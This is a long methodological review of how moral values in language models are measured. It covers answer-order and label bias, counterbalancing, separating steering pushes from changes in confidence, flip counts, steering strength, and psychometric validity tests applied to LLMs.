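Scherrer, Shi and colleagues used several wordings of each question in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Their survey, MoralChoice, gave 28 models 687 scenarios with a clearly better action and 680 without one. Each scenario came in three templates: choose A or B, repeat the preferred action word for word, or say yes or no to preferring one action over the other. With two orders for each template, this made six question forms. They sampled five or ten replies per form, sorted them by the action chosen to estimate each action's probability, and averaged the probabilities across forms with equal weight.

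An average near 50% is ambiguous, so they added two measures: the average uncertainty within a form, and consistency, which is 1 minus the average divergence between each form's probabilities and the overall average. For example, with only the two orders of the A-or-B template, a model that always replies "A" is certain each time but picks opposite actions, so it averages 50% and its consistency is 0. A model that gives the two actions equal probability in both orders also averages 50%, but it has a consistency of 1 and high uncertainty. Three small OpenAI models resembled the first case even on the easy scenarios, where they were confident within each form but contradicted themselves across orders and templates. The method detects such contradictions, but because it averages over the forms, it does not show which bias caused them.

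Zheng and colleagues (2024) traced most of the bias in multiple-choice tests to the option letters rather than the positions, according to the literature review in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). On questions with correct answers spread evenly over four letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred C. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and scored the text of the options, the spread in GPT-3.5's accuracy across the positions of the correct answer fell from 5.5 points to 1.0. Telling the models that the order was random did not help, nor did asking them to reason step by step.

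Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave survey questions to 43 models and found that the models generally preferred "A". Once they adjusted for order and labels, the answers were close to random. If a model's balanced margins are near zero on most items before steering, a single-order test measures almost only bias, and a small change in that bias can look like a new value.

### What the corrections change

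*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) compares two ways of correcting option bias in 41 open-weight models. It first splits a common bias score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of answers, into two factors. When every option appears equally often under every letter, the score is exactly the flip rate (the share of questions whose answer changes with the order) multiplied by the skew (how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters). Questions on which a model picks the same option whatever the order add equally to every letter's total, so only the other questions can make the totals uneven.

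One correction estimates how much the model favours each letter from a small sample of questions, then divides that preference out of all the answers. It reduced the skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged. The other asks each question with the options in one order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. However, the share of questions that the model got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points, because many of the answers that stopped changing became consistently wrong. In nine cases out of ten, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice. Moral items have no answer key for detecting such errors, so a stable answer shows only that the model no longer depends on the order.

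With two answers, multiplying each answer's probabilities across both orders is equivalent to the order correction. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so the log-probability gap between the two products is (g + p) + (g − p) = 2g. Ok and colleagues tested the method only on questions with three or more options, because a pair has only one other order. The combined answer to a pair cannot flip when the order is reversed, since it already includes both orders. A steering study with two-answer items therefore has to count flips in the original answers, because finding none after balancing gives no information about how steady the model is.

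Averages can stay steady when the order of the options changes, even if many individual answers do not. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested a safety-trained model on questions about social groups that the given text did not answer, so the correct option of the three was "unknown". Each of 1,402 questions was asked with the options in all three rotations. Using one fixed rotation misstated the average rate of choosing "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between "unknown" and naming a group depending on the rotation. Small errors in the average also affected whether the model reached the 93% pass mark Han had set in advance. Over a larger set of questions, the same model reached it under only two of ten random arrangements of the options.

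These questions were not moral dilemmas, and another model would have a different flip rate, but the result still suggests that any study counting changed verdicts should test both answer orders. If steering changes 5% of verdicts and reordering the answers changes 8%, the 5% is little evidence of a shift in values until the researcher shows that the changes hold in both orders. Ok and colleagues found that flips are concentrated on questions where the two leading options have similar probabilities. A small push from steering is also most likely to change the verdict on those questions.

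### Forced choices and rating scales

A rating scale avoids the words yes and no and records degrees of disapproval. In Huang's July results, the commercial models' ratings were fairly consistent. The stance θ, measured on a scale from −1 to +1, had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 across equivalent forms. In most of the models, it correlated at 0.82 to 0.90 with the choices they made in their own words.

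Smaller models did worse, in different ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a spread of 0.40 without reasoning. Nemotron-3-Nano's spread was only 0.20, but it rated nearly every dilemma close to the midpoint, so its ratings varied little between forms. Consistent ratings are informative only if the model also distinguishes between items.

Other evidence is much less favourable to ratings. According to Didenko and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Many such questionnaires include reversed items, on which agreeing means having less of the trait. People's ratings of ordinary and reversed items were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), but the models' were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81), so a model that gave high ratings to one kind tended to give them to the other. Such response habits explained 81 to 90% of the variance in the models' answers,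 compared with 9 to 16% in people's. Cronbach's alpha looked excellent (0.85 to 0.96) on questionnaires without reversed items but dropped to around zero or below on balanced ones.

The two results are compatible. Huang had each model rate both the act and its alternative, and used the difference between the ratings. This cancelled any tendency to give high ratings before Huang measured consistency. Meyer and colleagues show how large that tendency can be when nothing cancels it. Rating scales therefore need balancing as much as forced choices do, but by reversing the item or the scale rather than the order of two answers.

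A forced comparison between two acts prevents a model from rating everything high, since only one act can win, but it introduces position and label bias. Researchers disagree about which format exaggerates a model's values. Didenko and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues, who found that cultural differences grew when models could answer outside fixed options, and Moore and colleagues, who found answers fairly consistent across formats. Comparisons are practical for a logit test because the margin is a log-odds. A researcher can compute an average rating from the probabilities of the digits, but a shift in that average is measured in points on the scale and shrinks near the top or bottom. In Huang's July results, bias was also below 0.1 in every model when the choice was directly between two courses of action, which favours comparisons over yes-or-no verdicts where both are possible.

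### What counterbalancing can and cannot repair

Asking each item in both orders, before and after an intervention, removes any bias that depends only on position, even if the intervention has changed that bias. This doubles the number of prompts, but the added computation is small because the test reads only one answer token per prompt. Using both orders also gives p, and a study should report the change in p alongside the change in g. If p moved by 0.6 nats and g by 0.2, as in the invented example, steering mainly changed the position bias.

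Swapping the order does not remove the effect of differences between the answers themselves. In GYROval, the second option is longer on average (73 characters against 68) and more hedged. If a model favours hedged answers, it will choose that option in either position, and g will include that preference. GYROval also shows why a fixed order is risky. Its scores count how often a model picks the option that expresses a given value, and that option came second in 129 of the 141 items where Didenko and colleagues could identify it automatically. A model that favours second options would therefore score as having more of the value. A pilot found no substantial order effect, so the team kept the order fixed, but the size of the pilot is no longer on record. They plan to repeat the test in both orders.

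Like the correction for "true", this correction assumes that the pull is equally strong in both versions of the item, and two margins aren't enough to test that. More wordings help, but Luna's results show that two reasonable ways of reversing a question can give different biases, and we can't tell from the data which one is neutral.

Balancing also does not separate a model's stance from its decisiveness. In Huang's formula, the balanced margin is θ/s, where θ is the stance and a lower s means a more decisive model. The margin therefore grows if θ moves away from zero or if s falls. Switching on reasoning roughly halved s, from 0.27 to 0.15 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.30 to 0.13 in Nemotron. That would about double the balanced margin even if the model's stance had not moved.

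## Telling a changed verdict from changed confidence

Researchers who report only the average margin shift can mistake a model's greater confidence for a change in its values. To tell the two apart, they need to compare each item's shift with its starting margin.

### Slope and intercept

Suppose a researcher has the margin for every item before and after an intervention, already averaged over answer orders and wordings. Plotting one against the other and fitting a straight line gives

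margin after = a · (margin before) + c

The slope a measures confidence. Above 1, it moves every margin away from zero (sharpening), and between 0 and 1 it shrinks them all toward zero (flattening). The intercept c is a push in nats that is the same for every item. Averaging over the items gives

average shift = (a − 1) · (average margin before) + c

Take three invented items with margins of 1, 2 and 3 nats in favour of "wrong":

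| Intervention | a | c | Margins after | Average shift | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every margin | 2 | 0 | 2, 4, 6 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Subtract 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Double, then subtract 1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Give every item the same margin | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −2.2 | 3 |

Doubling the margins shifts the average more than subtracting 1.5 does, but only the subtraction changes a verdict. When the two are combined, the subtraction pushes toward "acceptable", but the average still moves toward "wrong". As long as a is positive, the items that started between 0 and −c/a flip. Subtracting 1.5 alone therefore flips any item between 0 and 1.5. If the margins also double, that range shrinks to 0 to 0.75, and the item at 1 keeps its verdict.

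Doubling every margin shouldn't count as a change in values, even though firmer condemnation could be seen as a stronger value. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 also doubles every margin, and nobody would say that a temperature setting alters a model's values. A change in values is more plausible when the slope differs between foundations. If steering doubles the margins for care and leaves the others unchanged, a general gain in confidence can't be the explanation. Researchers can check by fitting a line for each foundation, although 16 or 17 vignettes give only a rough slope.

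Sharpening does not affect the average shift when the starting margins average zero. Moral vignettes rarely meet this condition, because their writers designed them as violations and a model usually labels most of them wrong. wassname's headline "wrongness" score averages over violations, so it can rise when a model only becomes more certain. Adding clearly acceptable acts would bring the average starting margin closer to zero. It would also make c more reliable, because c is the fitted value for an item at even odds, and a set whose starting margins all lie between 2 and 4 nats has no items near that point.

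Sampling noise can look like flattening. When researchers estimate margins from repeated replies, random error in the starting margins pulls the fitted slope toward zero. Comparing two separate sets of replies from the unmodified model shows how much of the effect is noise.

### Pushes, sharpening and flattening in practice

There is evidence for each kind of change. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose that a steering vector changes the model's prior belief that it should act out a persona, and that the prompt then supplies evidence for or against that belief. Prior and evidence add up in log-odds, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input, in proportion to its strength. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make statements typical of a persona, such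 as a psychopath, and varied both the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the probabilities their account predicted had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's.

A constant push, like a constant lean toward "true", has little visible effect on clear-cut items, so it changes only the verdicts that were already close.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report an example of sharpening in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They built a vector to favour correct answers and applied it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector pushed the model toward whichever answer it already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. They suggest that such vectors often encode which answer is more likely instead of the concept they are named after. The questions were not moral vignettes,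 but the same could happen with a vector meant to strengthen care. If the test includes only items on which the model already favours care, the vector will appear to work. Items on which the model initially favours the other side would reveal the problem.

A model's preference can weaken more often than it reverses. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares models' ratings of reasonable and unreasonable versions of the same claim before and after inducing an emotion. Depending on the model, the gap between the ratings shrank in 18 to 52% of groups under positive emotion and 30 to 58% under negative emotion. The unreasonable version overtook the reasonable one in only 3 to 18% of groups under positive emotion and 4 to 20% under negative emotion.

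### Counting flips

Clark (2026), who also publishes tinymfv under the name wassname, encountered the sharpening problem in *AntiPaSTO* while developing a steering method for honesty. Clark first optimised the change in log probabilities, but this often made the model more confident in its original answer, turning a "no" into a firmer "no". Clark then switched to a score based on flipped answers, using yes-or-no dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. Answers to control questions, such as arithmetic or a favourite colour, should not change.

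The score gives credit only for flips in the intended direction beyond those in the wrong direction:

net correct = max(0, correct flips − wrong flips)

precision = net correct / (net correct + flips on control questions)

recall = net correct / number of honesty questions

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, times 100, with a further adjustment based on probability mass. Flips get more weight when the model started confident. Suppose steering flips 40 of 100 honesty questions the right way and 10 the wrong way, and also flips 20 control questions. Without the weights and the adjustment, net correct is 30, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.3 and the score is 40. An intervention that flips 25 honesty questions each way scores 0, the same as no intervention.

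Flip counts fail in the opposite way from average shifts, because they ignore any movement that stays on one side of zero. Movement toward zero can matter a great deal to users even when no verdict flips. If steering lowers a margin from 3 nats to 0.5, the verdict stays the same, but its probability falls from 95% to 62%, so about 33 of 100 sampled replies would change. Raising the same margin from 3 nats to 6 would change only four or five.

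Flip counts also depend on the choice of items. A shift of −1 nat flips only the items whose margins start between 0 and 1 nat, which might be 40% of one set and 5% of another. A model may therefore seem easier to steer on loyalty than on care just because its loyalty judgments started closer to even. Publishing the starting margins next to the flip rate lets readers check this.

Both problems affect how to interpret a result in *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026). Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along a direction that separates moral questions framed around a rule from those framed around outcomes. The test included ten scenarios whose correct answer was reversed between the two framings. On the outcome-framed questions, steering raised the margin for "acceptable" by an average of 2.61 nats and changed no answers. On the rule-framed questions, a comparable shift changed three answers and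 raised accuracy from 40% to 70%.

A general push of 2.6 nats toward "acceptable" flips only the items whose margins start between −2.6 and 0. It would therefore produce this result if three rule-framed questions and no outcome-framed ones started in that range. Shi argues instead that a general push would have flipped similar proportions in both framings, so the direction must act selectively. But Shi also attributes the lack of outcome-framed flips to the model's existing confidence on those questions, which is an explanation based on starting margins. With ten questions per framing, Shi treats the result as suggestive.

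On Shi's larger test set, steering raised accuracy only from 61.3% to 65.0%. Before steering, the model put the probability of "acceptable" below 10% on 59% of the examples. That is more than 2.2 nats from even odds, so even large shifts would leave many verdicts unchanged. The change in accuracy also undercounts changed verdicts, because new errors cancel new correct answers.

### Liga and Yu's threshold

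Liga and Yu's comparison with neutral sentences is a sensible control, but their results show that its usefulness depends heavily on running it at the right strength.

Each of the 284 sentences they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a partner that differs by a few words, such as lying "to save face" instead of "to save lives". Many of the pairs are variants made by replacing "morally" with "ethically" or adding an opening such as "In general", so there are fewer than 284 independent tests. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activation on one sentence from its activation on the other, at the last token, and added the difference back in ten layers. They first tested each layer at strength 0.8 and reversed the direction if the margin moved away from the permissive answer. At the best strength, 278 of the 284 margins moved toward the permissive answer, but that count is much less surprising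 because they had used the trial runs to set the directions.

They set a threshold of 0.078 nats from neutral shifts in both directions, pooled over strengths up to 1.0. The success rate, the share of moral sentences that passed the threshold in the expected direction, was 2.1% at strength 0.8, 3.5% at 1.0 and 20.1% at 1.2.

The threshold is set so that about 5% of neutral shifts exceed it. At strength 1.0, the highest at which Liga and Yu calibrated the threshold, 3.5% of moral sentences exceeded it. The neutral figure counts shifts in either direction, so 2.5% may be a fairer comparison, but even then the excess is only about three sentences out of 284. The headline figure of 20.1% comes from strength 1.2, which has no neutral comparison. If neutral shifts grew in proportion to strength, the threshold there should have been about 0.094. They may have grown faster, since the rate for moral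 sentences rose almost sixfold when strength increased by 20%. Liga and Yu also chose 1.2 because it did best on the same 284 pairs, which they acknowledge can inflate the result.

It is unclear how many verdicts changed. The model favoured the permissive answer on 253 of the 284 sentences before steering, so at most 31 could flip toward it. Liga and Yu report a rise from 253 to 278, but they also give 278 as the number of margins that moved in the permissive direction, which is a different quantity. When they steered only the five most contrasting neurons in each of two late layers, they report "flips" on all 284 pairs. These can't all be changes to a permissive verdict, because most verdicts were already permissive. To count as a success at the neuron level, a shift had to reach only 0.039 nats, half the main threshold, which is enough to move an evenly split item from 50% to 51%.

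Liga and Yu's check for side effects has the same weakness as a flip count. They compared the text that the model wrote after neutral prompts with and without steering, and found no difference in 852 comparisons. But they always took the most probable token, so the text would stay the same if steering shifted the probabilities without changing which token ranked first.

### Raising the strength

Testing several strengths helps to distinguish a push from damage. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured log-odds between opposed answers in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on tests of psychopathy, power-seeking and other concepts. At low strengths, the log-odds changed roughly in proportion to strength. The curve then bent and finally levelled off. Their formula for this, rewritten for a single item, is

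margin after = D · (margin before − b + w · k) + b

Here k is the strength, w is the push per unit of strength, and b is a fixed offset. D is a decay factor that starts near 1 and falls as steering moves the activations away from those the model normally produces. Multiplying out the formula gives a slope of D and an intercept of D · w · k + (1 − D) · b. A slope that falls as strength rises therefore suggests damage, and the intercept isolates the push only while D is close to 1. The formula fit well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but it does not cover sharpening because D can't exceed 1.

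Xu and colleagues also saw the damage in the answer mass, which was highest near zero steering strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that when steering is strong enough, the added vector dominates the activations and the logits no longer depend on the prompt. Every item then has the same margin, so the slope is 0. The vector and the two answer tokens determine that margin. It may be near zero, in which case all the margins seem to shrink, but it doesn't have to be. If it is −0.2, as in the invented table, every item that started positive flips, and a flip count would show a complete reversal of the model's morals even though the model is no longer responding to the question.

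Steering starts to damage a model well before that point. On a million tokens of web text, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering made every model worse at predicting the next token. The loss grew with the square of the steering strength near zero, so doubling a weak intervention doubles the push but roughly quadruples the damage. They recommend finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing a lower one that keeps the loss within a set limit.

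Other checks need generated text or separate tests. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports scores on general knowledge and language benchmarks at eleven steering strengths. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures reply length and the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. With one method of steering toward compassion, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, which a logit test would not detect.

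Random vectors of the same size are another useful control. At strength 40, Shi's direction moved margins by an average of 1.7 nats, ignoring sign, while two random vectors moved them by 0.8 and 0.6. Almost half of the movement could therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. However, the shifts from a random vector need not agree in sign across items, so c should separate a real direction from a random one better than the average absolute shift does. Shi also found that effects stopped growing steadily with strength above 60, and took the main measurements at 60.

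Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, avoided the dependence on items near zero by using a graded series. They steered Qwen3-32B toward short-term or long-term thinking, then asked whether to take one sum of money now or another later. The later sum ranged from equal to the immediate one up to 100 times as large, with delays from an hour to ten years. From the model's choices, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model would wait:

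| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate one | Share of choices to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly short-term (−128) | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strongly long-term (+128) | 1.12 | 80.4% |

Sharpening alone would not move the tipping point, because an item with a margin of zero stays at zero when every margin doubles. The movement therefore indicates a push. Random vectors had smaller effects with no consistent direction. Moderate long-term steering improved the model's scores on a travel-planning test, but the strongest setting, +128, lowered them, which is a sign of damage. The same design could be applied to moral verdicts by presenting one kind of act at increasing levels of severity, such as thefts of increasing value, and finding where the verdict changes.

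### Matching the measure to the claim

| Measure | Claim it can support | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | Margins moved toward one answer overall | Whether the model changed its stance or its confidence |
| Slope | The model became more or less decisive on these items | Which way its stance moved |
| Intercept | Items at even odds now lean toward one answer | Whether a value or a leftover answering habit caused the lean |
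| Flip rate | The favoured answer changed on this share of items | Movement that stays on one side of zero |
| Thresholded success | This share of items moved further than neutral text did at the same strength | Whether any verdict changed |

To claim that steering made a model more lenient, a researcher should be able to show that the intercept moves toward "acceptable" as strength rises and moves the other way when the vector is reversed. Answer mass should also hold steady, and the slope should stay near 1. The fitted line then predicts that verdicts that started between 0 and −c/a will flip. If verdicts well outside that range flip, a uniform shift and a change in confidence don't fully describe the intervention's effect. If those flips cluster in one foundation, the intervention may have acted on that foundation in particular.

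## Whether the items measure a value

A foundation's score may not measure that foundation, even when a shift holds up in both answer orders, leaves the model's confidence unchanged and is concentrated in that foundation. Psychologists have standard tests for this problem, and several groups have applied them to language models, with conflicting results.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reviews this research and adopts a strict definition of validity from Borsboom and colleagues. Under this definition, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. The standard tests provide only indirect evidence of this because, unlike a steering study, they don't try to change the attribute.

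### Agreement among items

Answers to items about the same value should agree with one another. Cronbach's alpha measures this agreement across many respondents, so researchers who study a single model must either create more respondents or define agreement differently.

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a 13-item survey about online shopping, not morality. The items cover whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent will keep buying from the site. Repeated runs of a model varied too little to serve as separate respondents, so the researchers began each run by giving one random item a random answer from 1 to 7. The model then answered the other items in random order, with all earlier answers in view. Over 500 runs, GPT-4o reached alphas of 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for 248 human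 shoppers. Of the four models, only LLaMA-2 fell below the usual standard of 0.70.

This procedure makes high alphas likely whether or not the model has an attitude. If the random first answer is that recommendations are useless, a model that stays consistent within the conversation will rate the other usefulness items low too. Lin points out that such consistency comes from the way models continue a text and is not evidence of a trait. Andersen and Dichas, who used fresh conversations, did not find this consistency.

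In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a definition that needs only one model at a time: items about the same value should get similar scores. They gave eight open-weight models a 40-item questionnaire covering the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security and power. On average, the value an item targets explained 53% of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with the roughly 23% that random groupings of the items would explain.

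Song and colleagues then repeated the analysis on everyday queries. Their dataset contains 104 real questions from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five candidate replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in a values questionnaire and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value if its ratings correlated with people's scores on that value. The team computed the log probability that each model assigns to each reply. The value a reply expressed explained no more of the variation in these log probabilities than expected by chance. In the same analysis, people's ratings did show some structure, but it was weak, with value explaining 8.4% of the variation against 2.3% expected by chance.

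A likely reason is that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about. When asked which value or personality trait a text measured, models scored an average of 0.69 to 0.83 on the questionnaires, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 on the replies. Song and colleagues also rewrote the questionnaires to make the target less obvious. In a personality test, for example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation that the target explained fell from 49% to 24% for personality, with a drop in all eight models. For values it fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be chance.

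Moral vignettes rarely name the foundation they target, but their writers chose acts that most people would assign to the same foundation, and a model can probably classify them too. A model's consistent answers to care items are better evidence of a value if they stay consistent after a similar rewriting.

### Repeated and reworded tests

Repeating a logit test gives no new information unless the model version has changed. Lin notes that evidence of reliability no longer applies once a provider updates the model, so a score that was stable in March may not be stable in September.

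Rewording the items is more informative. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the 30-item moral foundations questionnaire and two others, one on sexism and one on racism. They rephrased every item and had 144 Americans answer both versions to see how often people change their answers. On the moral questionnaire, the models gave the same answer to 41 to 85% of the items after rephrasing. Most models' consistency was within the human range on all three tests, but this standard was lenient because a model only had to avoid being an outlier among people.

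Reversing the order of the answer options changed more answers, even though it doesn't change the meaning. The models kept only 40 to 72% of their answers on the moral questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% on the sexism questionnaire. These figures count a move from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" as a change, so they overstate how far the scores moved.

In a steering study, two wordings of the same vignettes should give similar margin shifts, which is harder to achieve than similar margins. Suppose the two wordings give margins with a reliability of 0.9, both before and after steering, and the margins before and after correlate at 0.8. If the spread of the margins stays the same and the errors before and after are unrelated, the reliability of the shift is

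(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

Steering preserves most of the real differences between vignettes, so these largely cancel in the subtraction while the errors add up. Quirks of wording that steering doesn't affect also cancel, which would raise the shift's reliability above 0.5. As Lin notes, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A shift with a reliability of 0.5 could correlate with a change in behaviour at 0.71 at most, even if the underlying link were perfect.

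### Factor structure

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that would explain which items correlate across respondents. A moral test passes if its care items depend mainly on one dimension, its authority items on another, and so on. Lin reports that models' answers to personality questionnaires fit the human dimensions poorly. Li and colleagues found the expected three dimensions in their shopping survey, but the correlations behind them came from the same seeded conversations as the high alphas.

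Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because nobody has established what a proper sample of models would be. Repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for such a sample. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (*Beyond Value Benchmarks*, 2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements, ten times at each of two temperatures, and estimated each model's value structure from the differences between its rankings. Their method can't produce a structure when the rankings barely differ, so it would find none for a perfectly consistent model.

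Failure on this test is also hard to interpret, because Zakharin and Bates found that even people's answers to the moral foundations questionnaire don't fit the proposed dimensions well. Some evidence suggests that the questionnaires are the problem. Lin reports that Ye and colleagues extracted values from text that models wrote freely, and largely recovered the pattern that Schwartz's theory predicts.

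### Convergence with other tests

Two tests of the same value should agree, and tests of related traits should correlate as they do in people. Jung and colleagues checked three pairs of related traits across their 17 models. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, authority and benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and fairness and hostile sexism at −0.37. All three correlations have the same sign as in people. But with 17 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0 to 0.78, and the intervals for the other two include zero. Several of the models also come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

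In Song and colleagues' study, two value questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one questionnaire is a shortened version of the other and both use the same kind of rating scale. Meyer and colleagues' findings on reversed items showed that a habit of giving high ratings can produce much of the agreement between questionnaires. Agreement between tests in different formats would be more convincing. For example, a vector that raises care on yes-or-no verdicts should also raise it when the model chooses the worse of two acts.

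### Prediction of behaviour

A test of values should also predict what a model does elsewhere. Jung and colleagues paired each questionnaire with a task:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words.
- For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who said they were Black or white.
- For morality, they gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the relevant foundation.

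Across models, questionnaire scores correlated negatively or weakly positively with behaviour for every trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism in the questionnaire but wrote the most gender-stereotyped letters. Larger models in a family tended to score lower on racism but give more unequal housing recommendations.

The moral part of this result is the least secure. The models favoured authority in only 23 to 34% of the relevant dilemmas, so there was little variation to predict. Some of the dilemmas are also doubtful measures of a moral foundation. For instance, advising someone to confront a friend about her body odour counts as favouring purity. And with only 16 models in this analysis, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

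Song and colleagues ranked the ten values by questionnaire scores and by the log probabilities of replies to everyday queries. The two rankings correlated at only about 0.3, compared with 0.74 between the two questionnaires. Dividing the log probabilities by reply length did not remove the gap. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with. The human and model results are not quite comparable, though, because people rated how well a reply matched their thinking, whereas a model's log probability also depends on the reply's style. Song and colleagues did not collect the same ratings from the models.

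Li and colleagues reported good "predictive validity", but they predicted answers to the purchase items from other answers in the same conversation, which explained 44% of the variation for GPT-4o and 60% for people. They also reported "external validity" because usefulness and ease of use both raised purchase intentions in models, as in people. However, usefulness had the larger effect in all four models, while for people ease of use had about three times the effect of usefulness.

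| Study | Respondents | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 500 conversations with each model | Other answers in the same conversation | Mostly favourable |
| Jung and colleagues | 17 models | Other questionnaires, then letters, recommendations and advice | Expected links between questionnaires, none with behaviour |
| Song and colleagues | Eight models, one at a time | Probabilities of replies to everyday queries | Questionnaires agree with each other, much less with replies |

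The studies reach different verdicts mainly because they address different questions. Li and colleagues show that a model captures which survey answers usually occur together, which is useful for simulating shoppers. Jung and colleagues and Song and colleagues examine whether the answers generalise to other tasks, which is closer to what people mean by a model's values. Their results don't show that models lack values, because a better test might predict behaviour. Lin describes one such test, which Ma and colleagues adapted from a word-association test. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the models generated.

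### When the score moves and the trait doesn't

Psychologists often describe an item with a simple equation:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

In a logit test, the score is the item's margin. The loading is how strongly the item responds to the trait, and the intercept is the item's score when the trait is zero. (This intercept is not the c in the before-and-after line.) Suppose an item has an intercept of 1, a loading of 0.5 and a trait level of 2, so the margin is 2 nats. If steering raises the margin to 2.5, the trait may have risen to 3. Or the trait may still be 2 and the intercept may have risen to 1.5, for example because the model became more likely to say "wrong" in general.

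Several items with different loadings can help to separate the two explanations:

| Item | Loading | Shift if the trait rises by 1 | Shift if every intercept rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong indicator of care | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Weak indicator of care | 0.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Reversed item | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The reversed item works like the is_acceptable frame in tinymfv. But if steering raises each intercept in proportion to the item's loading, no analysis of these items can distinguish that from a change in the trait. Researchers also have to know the loadings, which they normally estimate from differences among many respondents. They could use loadings from human data, but only by assuming that the items work the same way in a model.

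Measurement invariance means that the loadings and intercepts stay the same across the groups or occasions that a researcher compares. Survey researchers disagree about how strictly to require it. According to Didenko and colleagues, some call the full requirement too restrictive for comparing countries, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations distort the conclusions. The human index behind GYROval does not meet the requirement across countries. A steering study can also violate it, even though the same model answers both times, because steering alters the computation that turns a judgment into an answer and so can easily change an intercept.

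Research on people has a name for this problem, response shift. A patient who adapts to a serious illness may report the same quality of life as before, because the illness has changed what "good" means to them. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in a questionnaire score, which have nothing to do with Cronbach's alpha:

- Alpha change is movement in the trait itself, on a scale that stays fixed.
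- Beta change is movement in the scale. A model might judge acts exactly as before but require a worse act before calling it "wrong".
- Gamma change is a change in what the concept covers. After steering toward care, a model might treat disobeying a parent as a way of hurting them, so that authority vignettes start to behave like care vignettes.

Only alpha change fits the usual reading of a margin shift. Beta change should produce similar shifts on all verdict items, whatever their foundation, and no shift when the model compares two acts. Gamma change is harder to detect. One sign would be that margins on vignettes from another foundation start to depend on details that used to affect only care vignettes, such as whether the victim is upset.

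Song and colleagues found evidence that interventions can break invariance. They compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. The share of variation explained by an item's target rose from 42% to 61% on the original values questionnaire but stayed at 45% on the disguised version. The tuned models therefore responded more strongly to obvious cues, and a before-and-after comparison on the original items would mix this effect with any change in values. Scores for socially desirable values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires but in 7 of 12 on the everyday replies.

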